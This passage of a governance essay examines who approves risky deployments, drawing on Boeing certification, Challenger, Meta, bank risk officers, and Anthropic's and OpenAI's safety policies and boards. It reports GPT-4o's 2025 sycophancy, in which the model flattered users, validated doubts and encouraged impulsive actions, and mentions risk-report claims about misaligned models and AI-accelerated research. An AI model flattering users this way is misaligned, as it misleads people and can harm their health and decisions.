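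The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals were wrong. The 29% may be more worrying than the 39%, because a regulator that relies on people to report pressure won't hear from those who are afraid to.

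Moving the experts to the regulator doesn't fully solve this. The same committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the FAA's own specialists, who didn't depend on Boeing for their pay. One of these cases was about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 so that the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and a manufacturer's managers face penalties for interfering with those employees. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress told the FAA that the new structure left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it uses to decide whom to furlough. NASA's separate funding and appraisals address this kind of retaliation.

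What the panel worried about appears to have happened at Boeing. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against the company for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. Congress had made such interference punishable about three years before the alleged incident.

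In the same month, the FAA restored a small part of the authority it had taken from Boeing after the crashes and later quality problems. Boeing could again issue the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This is a sensible test because the FAA can compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff.

### Testers who felt that something was off

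In a milder example, managers at OpenAI went ahead despite their experts' doubts. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

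OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a model that flattered users. Several changes to the training had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

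Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, try the update on a small share of users, and have experienced model designers talk to it in what they call a "vibe check". For one update, the automated tests and the user trial looked good, but some of the designers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the designers had no test result to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call".

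Like Boisjoly with his photographs, the designers had noticed something real that they couldn't quantify, while the evidence for launching came in numbers. But they were less clear than he had been. Several were mainly concerned about tone and style, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI doesn't describe any of them as asking to stop the launch. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt similarly about updates that proved harmless, so it is hard to know how many good launches would be delayed if an expert's unease were enough to stop them.

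A delay would have done little harm here, though, and the problem was easy to fix. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Nobody can reverse a space shuttle launch like that. But in three days a flattering chatbot can harm someone who asks it whether to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health.

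OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had mostly used tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, and few of them could block a release. The company now promised to treat these and other behaviour problems, including problems with a model's personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is expert impressions and the user trials look good. It didn't say who weighs those impressions or whether a tester can hold up a launch alone. Testers' concerns now count for more, but someone else still makes the decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group can also only make recommendations.

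### Meta's product teams

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has moved towards letting the people who build a feature judge its risks. For years, specialists in privacy and other harms had to approve a change before it reached users. The US broadcaster NPR (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would confirm that it had met them, and a human would review the change mostly when the team asked.

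Meta said in its defence that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complicated ones. That is the usual argument for sorting deployments by risk, and a good one. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's plan depends almost entirely on the launching team, because the person who signs off belongs to that team. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. An engineer who requests a human review would also be delaying their own project. As with Canada's questionnaire, the people who answer Meta's benefit from a low score. None of this shows that the new process has let more harm through, and Meta's old process had its own failures.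 But Meta could find out fairly easily by having specialists review a random sample of the instant decisions without telling the product teams which ones.

Krieger's remark also shows that "technical staff" is too broad a term. The engineer who wrote a feature knows how it works, while a child safety specialist may not be able to read the code but knows how people harm children online. Boisjoly's authority came from years of inspecting used seals, and a Thiokol engineer who worked on the parachutes would have had no better claim to decide than a manager.

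### A veto limited to safety

A deeper objection is that whether a risk is worth taking depends on what one gets in return, which isn't a technical question. This objection would apply even if the experts were perfectly informed and independent.

Engineers' expertise covers only part of the decision to launch. Suppose a launch has a probability *p* of causing a harm of size *H*, and waiting for more tests causes a loss of *D*. If the tests would catch the problem, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. If the harm is 50 times as bad as the delay, the launch should therefore wait when *p* is above 2%. Nobody is better placed than engineers to judge whether *p* is 1% or 5%. But they have no special knowledge of whether the harm is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as the delay, because that depends on who is harmed and what the delay holds up.

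On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy objected that if NASA adopted a minimum of 53°F, it might not be able to launch until April. The delay mattered, and someone had to weigh it, which Thiokol's engineers had not done. The mistake was that managers with a schedule and a customer to think about made the tradeoff themselves and did not tell anyone above them that there was one.

The usual reply to the objection is to split the decision. Someone accountable for the whole organisation sets a limit on acceptable risk in advance. The experts then decide whether a system is within that limit, and they can refuse a launch only if it isn't. They don't have to judge what the launch is worth, and an executive who wants it can't change the limit just before launch.

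Splitting the decision this way works only if somebody has set a limit. Stelling and colleagues found that few AI companies have set a clear one. At a company without one, a safety researcher with a veto would have to choose the limit case by case, which is the judgement the split was supposed to leave to others.

People whose only job is safety also have little to lose by refusing, because nobody blames them when a useful product comes out late. NASA deals with this by sending the decision to a higher level after a refusal, instead of treating the refusal as final. It also expects the technical authority, when agreeing that a risk is acceptable, to agree that the decision balances safety and mission success against cost and schedule. This second safeguard seems to me a mistake, or at least a compromise that gives up much of what the Columbia board wanted, which was engineers with no responsibility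 for cost or schedule.

A narrower veto would avoid most of these problems. Thiokol originally recommended against flying outside the temperatures for which it had data, without predicting that the seals would fail. An expert can make that judgement without estimating *p* or having a view on what the launch is worth. GPT-4o's testers could have used the same kind of veto, because the model was behaving oddly in a way that no launch test covered.

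Applied strictly, such a rule would stop every new frontier model, since each can do things that no earlier one could. So an expert who invokes it should have to name the test or evidence that would settle the matter, and the team that wants to launch should have to supply it. If no such test exists yet, the decision should go to someone senior enough to accept an unmeasured risk.

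## Leaving the decision to executives

At most AI companies, the chief executive is the person senior enough to accept an unmeasured risk. An executive can also reassign staff to work on reducing a risk, while a safety engineer with a veto can only block a launch. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

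A company bears all of the loss from a delay but only part of the harm from a disaster. Take again a harm that is 50 times as bad as the delay, so that a launch should wait when the chance of harm is above 2%. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, because most of the victims are strangers whom it will never fully compensate. The harm to the company is then only five times as bad as the delay, so waiting is in its interest only when the chance of harm is above 20%. Between 2% and 20%, launching is good for the company but bad for everyone taken together. An executive who cares about strangers will wait at a lower chance of harm than the company's interest requires, so the decision depends a lot on who the executive is.

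### How Anthropic decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its procedure centres on a risk report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model the public can use and some that only staff can use.

In-house specialists assess the dangers and write the draft. They have to set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Much of this involves judgements of degree. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if it did exist, Anthropic's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes a review of the assessment,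 written by Claude, the AI being assessed.

Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. For its update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let an internal Stress-Testing Team read the passages it had removed from the public version. The drafters can revise the report in response, but the people who decide also receive the internal comments. This improves on the Challenger launch, where the most senior officials never heard that the engineers had objected.

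At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy or develop as a result. The company doesn't bind them to a fixed limit on risk, so they judge both how dangerous a model is and whether its benefits are worth the danger. A limit set in advance would keep those two questions separate.

Once the executives have approved the report, they promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Ordinarily, the company can go ahead without either body's agreement.

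If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between risk reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

### When the board and the trust must agree

Anthropic makes one exception: both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the risk report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that a developer's model adds little danger because other companies' systems pose similar dangers anyway.

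Suppose that a new model would help criminals break into computer systems, and that a competitor already sells one that helps them just as much. The executives can approve the new model alone if their reason is that its filters block nearly all such requests, but they must involve the board and the trust if their main reason is that criminals could use the competitor's model. The second reason deserves more suspicion because, like Google's and Meta's thresholds, it lets the least careful company set the standard.

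Most real decisions would rest on both arguments, and Anthropic doesn't define a "major role". The RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so an official whose power the exception limits is also the first to judge whether it applies. The board and the trust would see the report afterwards and could object, but the launch might already have happened.

Anthropic must already describe competitors' models and safeguards in the report when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on the comparison with them. If those same conditions also triggered a requirement for approval by the board and the trust, the threshold for approval would be lower and leave much less to interpret.

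### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Besides approving deployments, the RSO reviews major contracts, checks whether safety work gets enough resources, receives reports that staff have broken the policy, and can propose changes to it. The same person therefore applies and interprets the policy and helps to revise it.

Anthropic has some protections against misuse of this position. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and they can take it to an executive who does not report to the RSO. At least one director must receive any complaint about the RSO. The board gets a quarterly summary of all such reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

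The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, or for who appoints the RSO and who can dismiss them. If both must approve, the RSO has a veto. But if the chief executive can replace the RSO, that veto depends on the RSO's willingness to lose the job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. A founder is harder to remove than an ordinary employee, but also has more reason than most to want the company to succeed.

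### From fixed promises to judgement

The executives had less discretion under the original policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The table lists later changes that affected who decides or how much discretion they have.

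| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | The board approves the tests in advance, and the company must pause if its safeguards fall short |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | The board stops approving the tests, and the RSO gets more duties |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry |
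| April 2026 | 3.2 | The LTBT can request an outside review of a risk report |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4 as current, so the executives' powers hadn't changed.

Anthropic took its board out of the testing process in 2024 because its best tests changed so often that asking directors to approve each set had become impractical. It now asked staff to argue that each model was far enough from a dangerous level. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few cases during their first year. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed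 minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

The change in May 2025 is harder to defend. On 14 May, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. It began applying that standard to its models the same month. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mostly from large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one barely changed the risk. That may well be right, but narrowing the standard in the month Anthropic first had to meet it makes it look as though the company couldn't meet the original. When Claude Opus 4 came out that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported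 that the company might already have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It kept its recommendations for the industry but no longer promised to follow them if its competitors didn't. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

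Anthropic (2026) gave a second reason, about evidence, when it announced the rewrite. The old policy relied on tests to show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

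If Anthropic is right about this, nobody could have made these decisions just by applying a fixed threshold, and somebody had to use judgement. That explains why the new policy relies on reports that argue a case, but not why two executives should be the ones to judge.

Critics and defenders of the rewrite disagree about how much was lost. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The old text had even warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an earlier Alignment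 Forum post, argued that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that calling it a commitment was misleading. On that reading, executives already had most of this discretion before the rewrite made it visible.

### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic's best-known cautious decision under the new policy was to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, which the policy didn't require. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about what this meant. On one reading, the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. On another, the model posed specific threats that called for a limited release, but not the kind of general danger the policy is meant to catch.

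The second reading fits the text better, since none of the four thresholds in the policy's current version is about hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in sensitive roles, and one concerns automated research. The executives therefore dealt with a risk that their own policy left out.

The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks if it publicly deployed a model this capable. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that partner organisations had been using the model well before 7 April, when the company announced it and published that discussion. This would have broken the rule only if giving a model to selected partners counts as "public" deployment, and the RSO interprets such terms.

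Anthropic gave the public access to a model of this class on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Under the policy, the decision belonged to the chief executive and the RSO, and the case for launching depended heavily on how well Fable's filters worked.

### A threshold crossed in a prospectus

The highest threshold in the policy is about AI speeding up its own development. It can be met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a 9-fold improvement. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

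In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the risk report with access to a private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that factor would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

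Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it used its filings with the US securities regulator to announce that it had crossed the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had concluded it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the 10 November filing also considered where the research was heading. Zinner looked for a separate announcement of the conclusion and found none.

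The filing attributes the determination to "we", as with Mythos Preview. The RSO is the most likely person to have made it, presumably with the chief executive, because the RSO has the power to interpret and apply the policy. The evidence includes forecasts, and Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't check the basis for the decision.

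Canada's scheme requires more senior approval for more dangerous systems, whereas at Anthropic the same two people decide even when the highest threshold is met. An outside reviewer must examine Anthropic's next risk report if the company concludes that a particular model has crossed that threshold and if redactions prevent readers from judging the risk themselves.

Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it has made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies, and on 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

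### The delays announced in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily while he called for legislation. The steps included three delays, which some press reports conflated.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring, and it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week delay to the release. But in the passage it quotes, Amodei gives no end date for the release pause and ties it to the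 classifiers.

Anthropic had other reasons for the pretraining delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expected to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

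Neither Johnson nor Lotz reports whether the RSO, the board or the LTBT took part in any of these decisions. Anthropic paused the release on evidence that the classifiers fell short of a standard it had set for itself, so its executives can also decide when the classifiers are good enough to resume.

Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. Its executives now have public shareholders who lose money when a release is late, which makes the delays more impressive but also increases the pressure to end them.

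### Amodei's defence

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Calvin objected to the February rewrite and to the heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance that included nothing binding about models used inside the company.

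Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, and defended the rewrite and the second framework as necessary flexibility. He described the other four, including the research spending, as ordinary business that predated his September call for a slowdown in AI development. He countered that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, put unusually strict biological filters on its models, refused to sell to companies based in China, and delayed Mythos. He argued that these actions had all cost the company money and together far outweighed Calvin's list.

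This rests on a theory Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a precaution is practical and others come under pressure to copy it. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, so staying near the front also serves safety. He admits a tension, since a company at the front also speeds up the whole field.

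Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still badly inadequate. If he is right, the strategy draws competitors into a race for capability and gets only insufficient precautions in return. He also thinks circumstances forced some of the decisions Anthropic takes credit for.

Some AI company employees are worried too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Researchers and employees who understood what releasing the models would mean told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold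 back even when this cost it money. The sources are anonymous and come from two companies, so it's unclear from the article how common the fear is at either one.

Amodei's list counters the claim that AI executives never give up money for safety, but not the claim that nobody can make them. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview under a policy that left it free to sell the model, and Amodei presents the November delays as voluntary too. These choices are a good reason to trust the people now in charge, but a much weaker reason to leave such decisions to executives in general. A less careful successor would have the same freedom, as would Amodei himself in a month when a competitor had just taken the lead.

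His list also has a selection problem, because a company announces the launches it delays but has no reason to announce that it considered a delay and decided against one. Outsiders would need to see both kinds of decision to know how often executives choose caution.

Executives' power to propose changes to the policy makes this worse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. A waiting period would be better. If a looser rule applied only to models whose training hadn't yet begun, executives couldn't relax a rule in order to release a model they already had. They could still fix a bad rule, which a ban on changes would prevent. Under a ban, the 2023 rules would have kept the company on tests that no longer measured the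 danger.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks have for decades had chief risk officers, whose role is much like the RSO's. They monitor how much a bank could lose on its loans and investments, and they report to the chief executive at some banks and directly to the board at others. The financial crisis of 2007–08 let economists test whether this difference mattered.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the stock returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) of up to 372 US banks. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though most of them still lost money. The usual signs of good governance, such as a more independent board,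 were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 large US bank holding companies. It included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next.

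Neither study proves that the reporting line or the officer's standing caused the better results. Banks weren't randomly assigned to an arrangement, and cautious directors may both want to hear from the risk officer directly and keep the bank out of reckless lending. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score, which makes it less likely that good results produced the strong risk department, but a cautious culture could still explain both. Their index also combines several features, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line.

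The comparison with AI is also limited because both studies mostly measure what happened to the bank and its shareholders. A risk officer who protects those is doing what the owners want, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. A board that hears about such a risk directly may still take it, for the same reason the chief executive would. Banks have long records of bad loans, whereas an RSO has to estimate the chance of catastrophes that have never happened.

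Still, the evidence supports making the RSO more independent of the chief executive, and doing so would take little effort. Anthropic's board could appoint the RSO, set the officer's pay and require its consent for any dismissal. The officer could meet the directors regularly without the chief executive present. If the RSO and the chief executive disagreed about a deployment, it would wait until the board had heard both of them. Directors would not have to read every risk report before a launch.

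Managers may become more guarded with an RSO who answers to the board, just as subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model withhold information from a superior who would use it to overrule them. The RSO would therefore need the right to see test results directly and to question the engineers who produced them.

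## Giving the board the last word

If the chief executive and the risk officer disagree about a deployment, directors can decide. OpenAI gives its directors a larger role, since a committee of them can delay or halt a release that every executive wants.

Directors are well placed to block a risky launch. They choose the chief executive, and most have careers elsewhere, so refusing is unlikely to threaten their livelihoods. But they meet only occasionally, and almost everything they know about a model comes from the company that wants to release it. OpenAI's board has run into this problem more than once since 2022.

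### From test results to the board

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, its staff run automated tests of how much the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the development of more capable AI. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether the model meets either of two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model brings a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

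If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on its safeguards. It must cover the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or suggest different conditions for deployment.

The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand information from management for this purpose.

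A board has less control over a launch if it can only reverse the decision than if it must approve it first, because directors who are busy, badly informed or undecided tend to do nothing. Doing nothing stops a launch that needs their approval but otherwise lets it go ahead, and customers may already be using the model by the time the directors object.

### The test in India

Requiring approval in advance doesn't help if someone deploys the model without asking. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, had the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had, according to Kevin Roose's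 *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), in the New York Times.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee brought it up with one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. At another meeting, chief executive Sam Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them.

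Toner's request shows that a part-time director with no access to the model can still catch a false statement, as long as there is a document to ask for. The India test was harder to catch because Microsoft already had the model and nobody told the board. A company can reduce that risk by giving partners access to a model only after the approver has signed off on that particular use.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

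On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no detailed explanation. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many also stood to lose money because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

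Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. A law firm hired to review Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required the board to dismiss him. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a lack of trust is also a safety problem when directors can't believe what they are told about safety.

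In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the chief executive, but the employees and Microsoft had real authority because they could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. The directors might have done better if they had explained themselves to the staff. Even so, dismissing a chief executive is a poor way to control deployments, because a director worried about one model will hesitate to risk the whole company over it. Employees and investors lose much less when the board holds back a single release, so they have less reason to revolt.

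### A committee without the chief executive

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it began with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, and OpenAI still listed him as one when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on his own management's decisions.

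Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Kolter became its chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* names three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

| Date | What the committee or board could do |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The committee recommends decisions to the full board |
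| September 2024 | The committee can delay a release |
| April 2025 | Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and the full board can reverse them |
| October 2025 | The committee, now part of the nonprofit, can require safeguards and halt a release |

As part of the 2024 changes, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* said the company would write a framework with clearly defined success criteria for launches, and that the SSC would approve it. This promise deserved more attention than Altman's departure, because directors who set the criteria in advance don't have to understand every test result, and management can't loosen them for a model it is eager to release. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework OpenAI published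 two months later gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't mention the committee approving the criteria.

### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let this go ahead in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Several of the concessions affect deployments:

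- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company board's meetings.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, free of charge.

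The rule about shareholders is unusual and addresses the main weakness of executives as approvers. In the earlier example, directors who ignore shareholders' money and fully count harm to strangers would delay a launch once the chance of disaster passed 2%, instead of 20%.

But the rule applies only to decisions about "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't published what those words cover. Choosing a launch date is usually a commercial decision as well. If management describes another month of testing as a scheduling matter, the directors could weigh the lost revenue.

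The SSC's power is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain reports that the agreements promise the committee a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, but the contract isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a launch needs the committee's approval first or can go ahead unless the committee blocks it.

OpenAI's published rules don't settle this. The Preparedness Framework dates from before the restructuring and still describes a single board. In May 2026 the company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. It refers readers to the appendix of the older document for who approves a deployment, and assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Management presents important changes to the newer document to both groups of directors "for oversight", which is less than asking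 for their approval.

### Two formal delays

Kolter gave the best evidence so far that the committee uses its power. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay of a model. Many other times, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he also said the company had not pushed back.

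The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. When a committee asks for missing data, management has to produce it or wait. The committee doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, unlike Thiokol's engineers, who were pressed to prove the night before the Challenger launch that launching was unsafe. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee normally looks at models before release, whatever the contract requires.

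His testimony omits most of what outsiders need to judge the committee. He didn't identify the models or explain what worried the directors. Outsiders also don't know how long the delays lasted, whether OpenAI changed anything before launching, or how many models the committee reviewed. Two delays in eight reviews would mean something different from two in eighty. The lack of pushback is encouraging if management accepted delays that hurt the business, but less so if the models weren't ready anyway.

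### Astra

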